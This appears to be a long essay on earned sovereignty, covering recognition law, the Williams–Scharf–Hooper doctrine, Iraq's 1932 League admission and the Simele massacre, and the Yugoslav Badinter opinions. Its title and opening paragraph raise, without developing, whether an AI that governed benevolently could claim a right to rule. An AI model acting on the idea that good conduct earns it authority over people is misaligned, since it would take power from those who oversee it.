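# Earned sovereignty: winning recognition by governing well, from Kosovo to artificial intelligence

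## What recognition is and what earned sovereignty proposes

Earned sovereignty is a doctrine in international law and diplomacy under which a territory that wants to leave a state gains sovereign powers, and possibly independence, in stages that may depend on its conduct. Paul Williams and Michael Scharf, two American law professors, and James Hooper, a former US diplomat, gave the doctrine its standard form in 2003. Its best-known application was in Kosovo, where the United Nations refused from 2002 to discuss the territory's legal future until its institutions had met published tests of good government. The idea behind such tests is that a body can win acceptance as a ruler by ruling well. This raises the question of whether an AI that governed benevolently could claim the right to rule on the same ground.

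### Becoming a state

Most accounts of statehood start from the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States, which the United States and a group of Latin American countries signed in 1933. Under its first article, a state has a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. The article sets no standard for the quality of the government. According to *What constitutes the sovereign state?* (2009), neither law nor practice offers cogent standards for how large a state must be, how many people it needs or what form its government should take.

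Recognition is a state's formal acceptance that another entity is a state, or that a body is a state's government. Lawyers have long disagreed about its legal effect. On the declaratory theory, an entity that meets the criteria for statehood is already a state, and recognition only acknowledges this. The Montevideo Convention follows this theory; under Article 3, a state's political existence does not depend on recognition by other states. On the constitutive theory, recognition creates the state in law, and an unrecognised entity lacks a state's rights however well it governs.

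Both theories have difficulties. If recognition creates states, a territory that half the world recognises is both a state and not a state. If recognition merely acknowledges them, it is hard to explain why governments fight over it, or what the fourth criterion means for a territory with which nobody will enter into relations. Most lawyers now lean towards the declaratory theory but concede much to the other, accepting that an entity stays outside the community of states, whatever its merits, if states collectively withhold recognition, usually by refusing it a UN seat. An entity that governs a territory and its people with little or no recognition is usually called a de facto state.

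Such an entity lacks the considerable benefits of sovereign status. *Earned Sovereignty* (Scharf, 2003) lists legal equality with other states, territorial integrity, and almost exclusive jurisdiction at home. Foreign courts generally cannot hear civil suits over a sovereign state's official acts. Its diplomats and head of state have immunity abroad, and it can make treaties and join international organisations. A dependent territory ordinarily has none of these benefits. For a place coming out of a war, the economic benefits matter as much as the legal ones, since recognition opens the way into the world's financial and security bodies. *Recognizing Kosovo's independence* (Bolton and Visoka, 2010) quotes Hajredin Kuçi, a deputy prime minister of Kosovo, who considered recognition as important as the declaration of independence.

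### Two principles that collide

A territory that wants to leave an existing state faces the principle of territorial integrity, which protects that state's borders. It usually bases its case on self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political status. The Aaland Islands, which belonged to Finland but whose people wanted to join Sweden, were an early test of the two principles. Jurists consulted by the League of Nations concluded in 1920 that a national group has no right to separate from a state simply by expressing the wish. A second commission held in 1921 that the islanders had a right to cultural autonomy but not to leave. It allowed for separation only where the state will not or cannot give the minority just guarantees. E-IR, a website on international relations, quotes a passage from the case that calls separation "an altogether exceptional solution, a last resort".

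Colonies later became independent in the name of self-determination, but attitudes to secession from existing states hardly changed. In 1970 U Thant, then UN Secretary-General, declared that the UN had never accepted the secession of part of a member state and never would. *The remedial right of secession in International Law* (Day, 2012) describes this position as widely accepted. The next year East Pakistan broke away and became Bangladesh, which the UN admitted in 1974.

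Lawyers have eased the conflict by dividing the right to self-determination in two. Internal self-determination means self-government within the state, and external self-determination means a state of one's own. The Supreme Court of Canada relied on that distinction in 1998, when it found that Quebec had no right to leave unilaterally. Under the standard formula, which Bolton and Visoka take from the jurist James Crawford, secession without the parent state's consent is legally neutral. The law does not forbid a territory to try to secede, but it offers no route to statehood that the parent state cannot block.

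The result has been many long wars. Williams and Jannotti Pecci (2004), in *Earned Sovereignty*, counted 75 conflicts over sovereignty or self-determination between 1956 and 2002. Uncontested agreements had resolved twelve and military victory another twelve. Of the rest, 22 were still going on and 29 were contained but unresolved, usually with peacekeepers separating the sides. The continuing conflicts had lasted nearly thirty years on average. Williams and Jannotti Pecci blame two ways of thinking, "sovereignty first", held by parent states and nervous third parties, and "self-determination first", held by secessionists. Both have come to serve as justifications for what their holders already intended to do.

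### Sovereignty as a bundle

The three articles that set out the alternative appeared together in the *Denver Journal of International Law & Policy*, with an introductory note, *Resolving Sovereignty-Based Conflicts* (Williams, Scharf and Hooper, 2003). The articles came from the Public International Law & Policy Group, which Williams co-founded to give free legal help in peace negotiations, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for the project. The note describes earned sovereignty as the managed transfer of sovereign authority and functions from a state to a territory within it. The territory may gain enough of these to seek recognition, or settle into stable autonomy.

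Earned sovereignty depends on the premise that sovereignty can be divided. Hooper and Williams (2003), in *Earned Sovereignty*, treat it as "a bundle of authority and functions" that several bodies can share, including foreign relations, defence, policing, immigration, currency, taxation, courts and schools. A dispute over indivisible sovereignty could only have a winner and a loser, but on this view a parent state can hand over schools and police this year and tax collection later, keep the army throughout, and postpone the question of who finally owns the territory.

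Scharf infers from historical cases that sovereignty is a spectrum, and he wants lawyers to accept a range of intermediate statuses along it. India signed the Treaty of Versailles and sat in the League of Nations while it was a British colony. Hong Kong was a founding member of the World Trade Organization while still under British rule. Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands hold UN seats although the United States controls their security policy. When the West German state was founded in 1949, the Allies controlled its foreign affairs and foreign trade.

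The examples show that governments can divide powers, but it is less clear whether they can divide status. Palau, for example, is a full member of the UN even though its foreign policy is restricted. A parent state can hand over customs posts one at a time, but other governments must eventually decide whether to exchange ambassadors with the territory. Transferring powers gradually postpones that decision and may make it easier, but it cannot remove the need for it, and the published doctrine includes no claim that it can.

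### The six elements

According to Hooper and Williams, three elements are present in every case. The process begins with shared sovereignty, in which the parent state and the territory each exercise some powers over the same land. Sometimes an international body takes the parent state's place. In East Timor, UN officials headed the ministries for internal security, justice and finance, while Timorese ministers ran infrastructure and social affairs. In the union that Serbia and Montenegro formed in 2003, the joint government had almost no original authority, and Montenegro used the euro while Serbia kept the dinar. Hooper and Williams see this stage as a cooling-off period, in which both sides can keep stating incompatible final aims as long as they stop fighting.

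Institution building goes on during the same period, as the territory sets up whatever it lacks for governing itself, often with foreign help. East Timor needed nearly everything, because Indonesian forces and allied militias had wrecked about 80 per cent of its infrastructure. Northern Ireland already had a functioning administration but needed political institutions, so negotiators designed a 108-member assembly in which key decisions require support from both communities.

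The last core element is the determination of final status, by referendum or by negotiation. The outcome can be anything from autonomy to independence. This determination "invariably", in the authors' word, involves the consent of the international community in the form of recognition, so foreign governments still make the final decision under earned sovereignty, as they did before it.

The three remaining elements are optional. Phased sovereignty is the gradual transfer of powers over a set period before the decision on status. The transfer can be reversed. In Northern Ireland, for example, the British government could suspend the assembly. Conditional sovereignty means that the territory must meet benchmarks, such as protecting minorities, building democratic institutions or keeping the peace with its neighbours, before it receives more powers or its status is decided. Constrained sovereignty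 means that limits remain on a new state after independence, such as the presence of foreign troops or administrators, or a ban on joining another country. Bosnia, already independent, had an internationally appointed High Representative who could impose or veto laws and dismiss officials at any level of government.

In *Making Bread from Broken Eggs*, Kirschner argues that both sides have reason to agree because each gains something. The parent state gets years of peace and some say over the conditions. The territory gets powers it can use at once and the prospect of a decision. Kirschner, who sat on the advisory council of Williams's group, sees the core elements as the steps of the process and the optional ones as tools for moving between them. In 2003 Williams and colleagues wrote that the parties almost always adopt the elements by mutual agreement, though outside powers sometimes impose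 them.

The word "earned" suggests that a test of conduct is the heart of the doctrine. The cases that Hooper and Williams assembled suggest otherwise.

| Dispute | How the parties were to settle status | Conditions on the territory |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | Negotiation with Serbia under international mediation | Eight sets of standards, before any talks on status |
| Israel and Palestine (the "Road Map") | Two international conferences | Elections, a constitution, reform of the security forces, an end to violence |
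| Bougainville (Papua New Guinea) | Referendum after 10 to 15 years, which the national parliament must ratify | Disposal of weapons and good governance, before the vote |
| Northern Ireland | Referendum on joining Ireland | Paramilitary disarmament, in order to keep devolved powers |
| East Timor | Referendum in 1999, before the transition began | Mostly procedural: consultation, an elected assembly, a constitution |
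| Bosnia | Already independent | None explicit, but supervision to last until the state could function |
| Serbia and Montenegro | Referendum after three years | None named |
| Southern Sudan | Referendum after six years | None |
| Western Sahara (a UN proposal) | Referendum within five years | None |

Only some of the nine arrangements make status depend on behaviour, and two of the nine, for Sudan and Western Sahara, simply fix a date. "Standards before status", the UN's policy in Kosovo, is therefore an example of just one of the six elements of earned sovereignty, the conditional one. It took the stricter of that element's two forms, because the UN attached the conditions to the decision on status itself. Hooper and Williams trace the conditional element to the European Community's 1991 guidelines for recognising new states in Eastern Europe. A year after that work, Williams and Jannotti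 Pecci blurred the distinction between element and whole by defining earned sovereignty as the "conditional and progressive" devolution of powers under international supervision, which makes two optional elements part of the definition.

Williams and Jannotti Pecci say that in most cases a territory that meets its benchmarks does not gain new powers automatically, because a monitoring authority evaluates its performance and has some discretion. Earning sovereignty is roughly like earning a promotion, in that good work makes a strong case but someone else decides.

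### The legal argument

To give the doctrine a legal basis, Scharf combines the idea of a spectrum with remedial secession, the claim that self-determination gives a people the right to leave a state that abuses it badly enough. This claim has some textual support, though not much, in the Declaration on Friendly Relations, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1970. The declaration affirms self-determination and then protects the territorial integrity of states that respect equal rights and have a government representing the whole people. Bolton and Visoka explain that supporters of remedial secession read this clause in reverse, so that a state that excludes or persecutes part of its population loses the protection. Bolton and Visoka also draw on the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who names three wrongs that justify leaving: large-scale and persistent violations of basic human rights, unjust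 annexation, and persistent breach of agreements on autonomy.

Abuse weakens the parent state's claim to the territory. The spectrum then allows the territory a status between province and state, and the six elements describe how it might move along that spectrum. On this argument, the territory's entitlement comes from the parent state's bad conduct. The territory's own good conduct matters later, as a condition on how far and how fast it may move. A province that governed itself very well inside a decent state would therefore have no claim under remedial secession, a consequence that deserves more attention than the doctrine's supporters give it.

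In *Contingent Sovereignty, Territorial Integrity and the Sanctity of Borders*, Elden (2012) compares earned sovereignty with "contingent sovereignty", a notion linked to humanitarian intervention, and finds that contingent sovereignty has had much more international support. Governments seem to have been more willing to question an existing state's sovereignty than to endorse a way for new states to acquire it.

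Remedial secession is also the weakest part of the legal case, because states do not agree that it exists. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence, the International Court of Justice noted "radically different views" on the doctrine and found it unnecessary to rule on it. Finland, Ireland, Poland and the United Kingdom had referred to the doctrine explicitly in written comments to the Court, while Serbia, Russia, Spain and five others had opposed it. Jure Vidmar, a legal scholar whose study Bolton and Visoka cite, examined Bangladesh, the Baltic republics and Kosovo and concluded that remedial secession is not a legal entitlement. On Vidmar's reading, it strengthens an oppressed group's political and moral case, which may encourage other states to recognise the group.

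Customary international law binds states when they generally follow a practice and accept it as law. In 2003 Williams and colleagues, the founders of earned sovereignty, expressly denied that their approach had reached that point or that it suited every conflict. They were asking for less than their critics sometimes suppose. This answers the complaint that earned sovereignty is not law, but it also means admitting that no territory can demand it.

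### Description and advocacy

Hooper and Williams wrote that they aimed to explore how negotiators already practised earned sovereignty, not to argue for a new method. They called its origins uncertain, but it began as advice. Bolton and Visoka trace it to a 1998 memorandum by the Public International Law & Policy Group and the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, which proposed "intermediate sovereignty" as a solution for Kosovo. The two organisations argued that Serbian abuses entitled the Kosovars to heightened sovereignty at once, but that the Kosovars would have to earn the rest over three to five years by showing their commitment to democracy, human rights and regional security. Williams (2011) gives the same account of its origin in *Earned Sovereignty*.

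By 2003 Williams had assisted nearly a dozen states and territories in peace negotiations and had served on delegations at Dayton, at Rambouillet and in the talks between Belgrade and Podgorica. The Bosnian, Kosovan and Serbian-Montenegrin rows of the table come from those negotiations. His involvement weakens the inference from nine agreements to a trend among states, because one of the people reporting the trend had helped to produce three of the nine. It does not make the description false, and it presumably made it better informed.

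The choice of cases raises a further doubt. Hooper and Williams deliberately included failed and unsigned agreements, reasonably, since an agreement's success depends on much besides its text. The Road Map was already suspended when they wrote, and the Western Sahara plan was only a proposal. But the core elements are so broad (share some powers, build some institutions, decide later) that most interim peace settlements would qualify. Finding them in nine agreements shows that negotiators like interim periods, but doesn't show whether those periods work.

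Williams's later restatements make that harder to judge. The 2011 article described the approach as "tried and tested" rather than "emerging", and said that Kosovo and South Sudan had fully realised it, though South Sudan had been independent for only a few months. After civil war broke out there in December 2013, Williams, Avoryie and Armstrong (2015) reached a different verdict in *Earned Sovereignty Revisited*. They argued that the government in Khartoum had never meant to share power, and that foreign governments had been so anxious to keep Sudan whole that they neglected to build southern institutions. They blamed the failure on "sovereignty first" thinking.

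They may well be right about the causes. But the same six-year interim period had served as a model success in 2011, and a method is difficult to test if its cases count only while they go well. The 2015 article lists Serbia and Montenegro, East Timor, Northern Ireland and Bougainville as successes, though Bougainville had not yet held its referendum. It does not list Kosovo or South Sudan. *Creating a Strategic Framework for Addressing the Conflict between Sovereignty and Self-Determination* (Williams, 2016), testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, again described the approach as "emerging".

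The argument about incentives in these later pieces is stronger than the scorekeeping. If governments respond to every movement by reaffirming existing borders, then recognise the few that win by force, they teach the others to fight. The 2015 article proposes a "dual approach" to break this pattern. The parent state and the territory would start at home, through the courts, a non-binding referendum or a national dialogue, and each would build a record of good faith. Outside powers would engage both early, before any violence. In the testimony, Williams made the point about Europe, where the European Union had no coherent policy when Scotland and Catalonia held votes on independence in 2014.

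### Objections from both sides

Earned sovereignty has opponents in both of the camps it was meant to reconcile. Defenders of existing borders fear that a recognised way to leave a state will encourage more territories to leave. Supporters of self-determination fear that a people with a right to independence will now have to qualify for it first. Williams and Jannotti Pecci reply that the approach is neutral between outcomes, can end in autonomy as well as independence, and generally needs both parties' consent. This reply answers the first group better than the second, because a people that already has a right to its own state is worse off under a neutral process run partly by the parent state.

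Other critics accept the approach but object to how people apply it. Williams reports several of their concerns: that outsiders may withhold power for too long, that local people need to own the process, and that standards must be achievable, with a clear end point. By 2015 Williams and colleagues had accepted much of this criticism. They wanted benchmarks to be realistic, fair and not biased towards keeping the parent state intact, and they wanted the territory to help write them. They did not say who would intervene if the evaluators kept finding fault.

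Proponents have made no such concession to the objection about scope. Bolton and Visoka point out that nothing in the doctrine restricts it to severe cases, so a region with wide devolved powers in a functioning democracy could announce that it had earned the right to exercise them abroad as well. They propose merging the doctrine with remedial secession, so that internationally supervised sovereignty is available only as a last resort against gross violations of human rights. Williams instead sees the process as a routine way to keep disputes from turning violent, and recommends adapting it to peaceful ones like Scotland's.

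Some evidence supports Bolton and Visoka's worry, because claimants do adopt the vocabulary. Williams records that a legal adviser to the Tamil cause in Sri Lanka wanted earned sovereignty discussed in negotiations, and that Moro negotiators in the Philippines got its stages into a 2008 agreement, which the country's Supreme Court then blocked. The International Crisis Group reported in 2006 that the Abkhaz, who had broken away from Georgia, believed they were already earning their sovereignty. Russia recognised Abkhazia two years later, and only a handful of states followed.

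## Iraq, 1930 to 1933: conditions for leaving League supervision

Readiness tests for new states are much older than the doctrine of earned sovereignty. In 1931 the League of Nations set general conditions for releasing a territory from its supervision, and applied them to Iraq. The League found that Iraq met them, took written guarantees for minorities and admitted the country in October 1932. Ten months later Iraqi troops massacred Assyrians, a Christian minority that the guarantees covered.

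### What Britain wanted

After the First World War, the victorious Allies took over Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces as mandates, territories they governed under League supervision. Article 22 of the League's Covenant described some of them as nearly ready for independence, needing a mandatory power's advice and assistance only until they could "stand alone". Britain received the mandate for Iraq in 1920 and reported every year to the Permanent Mandates Commission. The Commission was a panel of experts, several of them retired colonial officials, who advised the League's Council.

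The mandate was unpopular in Iraq from the start. Britain put relations on a treaty basis in 1922, and later promised to press for Iraq's admission to the League in 1932 if the country made satisfactory progress. That condition offended Iraqi nationalists, so Britain dropped it. According to the preamble of *The Anglo-Iraqi Treaty of 1930* (1930), Britain told Baghdad in September 1929 that it would support admission "without qualification or proviso". Britain, which would supply most of the evidence about Iraq's fitness, had therefore promised its support before the Commission had written any conditions and almost two years before the examination.

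Britain could give up the mandate because the treaty protected its main interests for 25 years. It kept air bases near Basra and west of the Euphrates, and its troops could cross the country by road, rail and river. Iraq agreed to use weapons of British types and to hire any foreign military instructors from Britain. Any later treaty had to keep protecting Britain's "essential communications". Iraq alone became responsible for internal order, and the treaty contains no provision for minorities. The military terms amounted to what the later doctrine calls constrained sovereignty, but the constraints served Britain rather than Iraq's population.

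### The conditions and the verdict

The Commission drafted its general conditions in June 1931, and the Council adopted them that September. The Commission's November report on Iraq, included in the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twenty-First Session* (1931), covers the five conditions one by one.

| What a territory must have | What the Commission concluded about Iraq |
|---|---|
| A settled government, and an administration able to keep essential services running | Britain said that Iraq had both, and the Commission had no information to the contrary |
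| The capacity to maintain its territorial integrity and political independence | Iraq's own forces could not do this, but League membership and the British alliance would make up for it |
| The ability to keep the peace throughout its territory | Britain said that the army and police were sufficient, and the Commission had no information to the contrary |
| Enough money for the normal needs of government | Present finances were sound, but the Commission gave no opinion on a financial system with untested credit and a currency not yet in circulation |
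| Laws and courts that give equal and regular justice to all | Iraq had them, subject to some improvements and to continued judicial guarantees |

The Commission judged Iraq leniently. On two of the five points it accepted Britain's word because nothing contradicted it. On defence, it treated the benefits Iraq would gain from League membership as evidence that Iraq qualified for membership. It wrote that a country needed not only institutions but also the social conditions and "civic spirit" to make them work, yet it conceded that it had never been able to observe Iraq at first hand. It relied on British reports, British answers to questions, and petitions that it read alongside British comments. It also agreed with Britain that Iraq need not reach an ideal standard of efficiency, which was reasonable enough, since few League members would have met one.

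Besides the conditions, the Commission required guarantees about the future. Many of these protected outsiders, including foreigners with legal privileges, religious missions, creditors and treaty partners. The guarantee for racial, linguistic and religious minorities was the most elaborate. Iraq had to make a formal declaration to the Council, containing the general protections that several European states had already accepted and any special ones that the Council and Iraq agreed on. Minorities, or anyone acting for them, could petition the League. Iraq could not change the provisions without the consent of a Council majority. Any Council member could raise a breach, and the Permanent Court of International Justice could give a final ruling on disputes.

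### Doubts and petitions

Several members of the Commission were uneasy, partly because of a property case in Baghdad recorded in the minutes of the June session (League of Nations, 1931). Iraq's highest court had voted two to one, with its British president dissenting, to award Shia claimants a house also claimed by the Bahais, a small religious minority. The government then proposed to expropriate the house and turn it into a dispensary. Pierre Orts, the Belgian member, pointed out that the compensation would go to the winners of a biased judgment. He added that this had happened while Britain still had influence and Iraq had every reason to please the Council. Sir Francis Humphrys, the British High Commissioner, replied that it was the only Iraqi judgment in eleven years whose justice Britain had questioned.

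The League had attached the largely Kurdish north to Iraq in the mid-1920s on the understanding that Kurds would have their own officials and the use of their language. In a petition of March 1931, Kurds protested that Iraq was disregarding these guarantees. In the Kurdish areas, 100 of the 756 officials at the end of 1930 were not Kurds and knew no Kurdish. Humphrys answered that the figures were already out of date, and that some clerks had to work in Arabic because offices used it to correspond with Baghdad. A London committee sent further petitions on behalf of Iraq's non-Muslims, including the Assyrians.

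Lord Lugard, the British member and a former governor of Nigeria, asked who would watch over the minorities after the mandate. A League commissioner in Iraq might do it, but would know little without officials on the frontiers, and appointing one would amount to admitting that Iraq could not stand alone. William Rappard, the Swiss member, asked how Britain would hold its ground after independence when it had repeatedly given way to Iraqi demands while Iraq was still dependent and British troops were there. Humphrys thought negotiations would be easier between equals. He also said he could not guarantee that Iraq would not use all its forces against a minority that rebelled.

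Britain's representative told the Commission that if Iraq proved unworthy of the confidence placed in it, "the moral responsibility must rest with His Majesty's Government". The Commission wrote in its November report that it could not have contemplated ending the mandate without this assurance. The assurance did not oblige Britain to do anything. The treaty did not require Britain to help keep order inside Iraq, and Lugard recalled a letter in which the Foreign Office said Britain would be no more responsible after the mandate than any other foreign power.

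### The declaration, admission and Simele

Iraq made its declaration on 30 May 1932. Atour's *Iraq Admission to the League of Nations* (2000), a collection of official texts on an Assyrian website, reproduces it in full. Iraq accepted the minority provisions as fundamental laws that no other law or official action could override. It promised equality before the law, fair representation of minorities in elections, and primary teaching in a minority's language where that minority was numerous. Kurdish was to be an official language alongside Arabic in the mainly Kurdish districts. Nuri al-Said, the prime minister, signed for Iraq, as he had signed the treaty with Britain. When it applied to the League that July, the government noted that seventeen states had already recognised the kingdom. Iraq joined on 3 October 1932, the first mandated territory to do so.

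Many of Iraq's Assyrians were refugees from the mountains of south-eastern Turkey. Britain had recruited their men as soldiers, which hurt their standing with Iraqi nationalists. Their patriarch, the Mar Shimun, wanted autonomy for them inside Iraq. On 15 December 1932, ten weeks after Iraq joined the League, the Council agreed with the Commission that it could not accept this demand, and welcomed Iraq's declared intentions towards the Assyrians. The resolution is in a British file on the affair, Qatar Digital Library's *Coll 17/16(1) 'Iraq. The Assyrian Crisis'*.

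In July 1933 several hundred armed Assyrians crossed into French-ruled Syria. When they tried to return in early August, they fought with Iraqi troops at the border. The army in the north, under Bakr Sidqi, then attacked Assyrians who had taken no part. The catalogue of the Qatar Digital Library lists reports of the looting and burning of villages around Dohuk, the murder of prisoners, and the massacre at Simele, where soldiers killed disarmed men who had gathered near the police post for safety. British estimates put the dead at about 600 for the month, roughly half of them at Simele. Assyrian sources give about 3,000, and sometimes more. The figures differ partly because some cover a single village and others the whole district, but no independent body made a count at the time that could settle the question.

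The petition procedure worked up to a point. The Mar Shimun wrote to Geneva, and the Council put the question on its agenda. The League of Nations' *Protection of Minorities in Iraq* (1933) names Mexico, the Irish Free State and Norway as the governments that asked it to do so. Britain, which had accepted the moral responsibility, was not among them. Although the League had guaranteed the Assyrians' safety in Iraq, the committee appointed by the Council spent most of its time looking for somewhere else for them to live. It considered Brazil and British Guiana, and several thousand people eventually settled in Syria. Iraq kept its League seat and faced no penalty.

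### The commitment problem

A government that wants status has good reason to promise whatever its examiners ask. Once it has the status, that reason is gone, and the examiners have given up their best means of enforcing the promise. This commitment problem can arise even when the promise is sincere. Nuri may have meant every article of the declaration he signed in May 1932, but he was no longer prime minister when the army reached Simele in August 1933, and the declaration did not restrain the general in command.

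The League tried to bind Iraq by putting the minority provisions under its own guarantee and giving the Permanent Court jurisdiction. The minorities had a petition procedure, but every step depended on another government choosing to act, and the declaration had no clause for restoring the mandate. Britain was better able to enforce Iraq's promises to it because it had air bases in the country. In 1941, when a hostile government in Baghdad resisted troop movements that Britain claimed as a treaty right, Britain went to war and removed it.

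The minority guarantees were also short-lived in law, though their legal status made little difference to the people they covered. A 1950 UN study in Atour's collection found that the League's dissolution had suspended Iraq's obligations, which would revive only if the UN took the League's place. An internal UN memorandum of 1992 argued instead that Iraq could not have cancelled the pledges by itself and that they remained fully in force.

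Much of the record supports the objection that Iraq never met the conditions, so none of this shows a broken commitment. Britain had promised its backing in advance, the Commission passed Iraq on some points because it had no evidence to the contrary, and the Bahai case suggested that minorities could not rely on the courts even under supervision. The Commission also applied the wrong test by asking whether the government could keep the peace, which is largely a question about strength. Humphrys cited the army's good performance against a Kurdish rebellion as evidence that it could, but the Assyrians needed an army that would show restraint. Count de Penha Garcia, the Portuguese member, had asked whether Iraq could keep order "without violence or bias", and Humphrys answered by praising the police.

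Iraq did not have a good record before independence, so its case cannot show that a state with one will abandon it afterwards. Good conduct under supervision is evidence of how a government behaves under supervision, but it is weaker evidence of what that government, or its successor, will do when nobody can withhold anything from it. A stricter Commission might have refused Iraq in 1931 and kept its leverage, but it would have faced the same problem whenever it agreed to independence. Later negotiators tried to keep some control after independence, as with Kosovo's supervised independence, but they faced Lugard's worry that a supervised state does not look like one that can stand alone.

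### Preparedness as a pretext

Iraq was the only mandate that ended through this procedure. After the Second World War, the colonies' demands for independence displaced the idea that they should first pass a test for it. In December 1960 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples, by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, including Britain, France and the United States. Its third paragraph states that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

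The resolution strengthened the charge, which critics still make, that readiness tests continue colonial tutelage under another name. The League itself used the word in Article 22, which referred to "tutelage" by "advanced nations", and Iraq complained in its application to the League that a mandate implied a tutelage unsuited to a country already largely independent. The main grounds for the charge are that the examiners have interests of their own, as the air bases show, and that they hold newcomers to rules they don't accept for themselves. The 1950 study lists seventeen international undertakings on minorities, from Poland's to Iraq's, and none of them imposed duties on Britain or France towards minorities at home.

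Both points are sound, though Iraq is an awkward example of the abuse that the resolution condemned, because the test there did not delay independence. Britain had already decided to leave when the test certified Iraq as ready, and the people who asked for more outside supervision were Kurds and Assyrians. Under a rule against testing, Iraq would have become independent at least as early and made fewer pledges to its minorities, or none. The minorities may have been no worse off, since the pledges did little to protect them in 1933.

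Under Resolution 1514, a colony no longer had to prove that it was ready for independence, but a province that wanted to leave an existing state got no such exemption. The resolution's sixth paragraph condemns any attempt to break up a country, a limit that matters for every later case.

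## The Yugoslav republics, 1991 to 1993: European tests for recognition

The rule against breaking up countries gave western governments little guidance when Yugoslavia began to fall apart in 1991. Yugoslavia was a federation of six republics: Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Macedonia, Serbia and Montenegro. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on 25 June, and the federal army fought to stop them. The European Community, the twelve-member forerunner of the European Union, led the mediation. In December it published conditions for recognising new states, and in January 1992 five judges reported on which republics had met them. Governments followed the judges' advice on only some of the republics.

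Until then the Community had withheld recognition, partly because it feared encouraging the Soviet republics to leave as well. By December the Soviet Union was collapsing anyway. Rich (1993), in *Recognition of States*, argues that the Community began attaching conditions to recognition to gain influence, since mediators had nothing to bargain with if recognition merely acknowledged a fact.

### The two declarations

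Community foreign ministers adopted two declarations in Brussels on 16 December 1991. Noterdaeme, Mérimée and Hannay (1991), the Belgian, French and British ambassadors to the UN, sent the texts to the Security Council in their *Letter dated 17 December 1991*. The first declaration contains the guidelines for new states in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, with five general requirements:

- respect for the UN Charter, the Helsinki Final Act and the Charter of Paris, above all their provisions on human rights, democratic government and the rule of law
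- guaranteed rights for minorities and for national and ethnic groups
- respect for all frontiers, which could change only peacefully and by agreement
- acceptance of existing commitments on disarmament, nuclear non-proliferation and regional security
- a commitment to settle regional disputes and questions of state succession by agreement, if necessary through arbitration

Ministers also ruled out recognising any entity that resulted from aggression, and said they would consider how recognition would affect neighbouring states. They made the whole policy subject to "the political realities in each case".

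The second declaration applied the guidelines to Yugoslavia and added further conditions. A republic had to accept the draft convention, a settlement under discussion at the Community's peace conference, and especially its chapter on human rights and ethnic groups. It had to keep supporting the conference and the UN's peace efforts. It also had to guarantee that it had no territorial claims on a neighbouring Community country and would not conduct hostile propaganda against one, including by using a name that implied such claims. Greece wanted that clause because of Macedonia, which shares its name with a region of northern Greece.

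Republics had until 23 December to apply. Lord Carrington, the former British foreign secretary who chaired the conference, would pass the applications to its Arbitration Commission for advice, and ministers would implement their decision on 15 January. The Commission consisted of the heads of the French, German, Italian, Spanish and Belgian constitutional courts, and became known as the Badinter Commission after its president, Robert Badinter of France. Craven (1996), in *The European Community Arbitration Commission on Yugoslavia*, notes that Yugoslavia's federal presidency was supposed to name two of the five members but could not agree on candidates. The Commission's opinions were not binding. It turned down requests for hearings and never sent anyone to Yugoslavia, relying on documents as the League's experts had for Iraq. It issued a questionnaire on 24 December and delivered its opinions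 on 11 January, so it examined four republics, one of them at war, in less than three weeks.

They could hardly have done much more, because most of the conditions only required promises. A government can make a promise quickly, but nobody can tell for years whether it will keep it. The former Soviet republics did not even have to go before the Commission. According to Rich, the Community decided on 31 December to recognise eight of them after receiving assurances that they would fulfil the guidelines. Hooper and Williams, who trace conditional sovereignty to this policy, call it "earned recognition", but a republic could meet nearly all of its terms without having governed well.

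### Four applications

Serbia and Montenegro declined the offer, saying that the great powers had already recognised them in 1878. The other four republics applied. Kosovo could not, because it was a province of Serbia and the Community had invited only republics.

The Commission had already removed a large legal obstacle by finding, in its first opinion, dated 29 November 1991, that Yugoslavia was "in the process of dissolution". On that view the parent state was disappearing, so the republics were not seceding from it and did not need its consent. Craven thinks this finding may explain why governments recognised Croatia and Bosnia so early, when neither republic's government fully controlled its territory.

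| Republic | The Commission's finding, 11 January 1992 | What Community governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | It met the conditions | Recognised it on 15 January 1992 |
| Croatia | It met the conditions, except that its law lacked part of the required protection for minorities | Recognised it on 15 January 1992, after Germany had done so in December |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | The people's will for independence was not fully established, and a referendum might establish it | Announced recognition on 6 April 1992, after a referendum |
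| Macedonia | It met the conditions, and its name implied no territorial claim | Refused in January 1992, and recognised it only after it joined the UN in April 1993 |

Slovenia was the easy case. Its voters had backed independence in a plebiscite in December 1990, and the federal army had withdrawn after a short war. Craven considers it the only republic that might count as nationally homogeneous. The Commission found in Opinion 7 that Slovenia satisfied the tests.

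The main issue in Opinion 5, on Croatia, was the rights of the Serb minority. The draft convention gave minorities a "special status" with substantial autonomy in local government, policing, courts and schools. The Commission had just advised, in Opinion 2, that the Serbs of Croatia and Bosnia were entitled to minority rights but that self-determination could not change the borders, so these guarantees were most of what the Serbs would get. Croatia's constitutional law of 4 December 1991 left some of them out. The Commission said Croatia should add them and found that it met the other conditions. President Franjo Tudjman wrote to Badinter accepting the provisions in principle, and the Community recognised Croatia on 15 January.

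Hooper and Williams write that the Community recognised Slovenia and Croatia "upon the recommendation" of the Commission. They are right about Slovenia. On Croatia, Craven writes almost the opposite, that governments went ahead despite the Commission's findings, while Rich treats Tudjman's letter as having resolved the Commission's concern. The reservation in Opinion 5 supports Craven, although he overstates the point a little, since the Commission found only one defect. It had asked for a change in the law, which Tudjman's letter did not make. Croatia amended the law on 8 May, almost four months after recognition. In its *Observations on Croatian Constitutional Law* (online 2021), the Commission then considered whether the amended version reflected everything Croatia had accepted.

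Rich dates Germany's recognition of Croatia and Slovenia to 19 December, three days after the declarations and more than three weeks before the opinions, although Germany did not upgrade its consulates in Zagreb and Ljubljana until 15 January. The other members could then either follow Germany or publicly split with it, and following Opinion 5 strictly would have meant a split.

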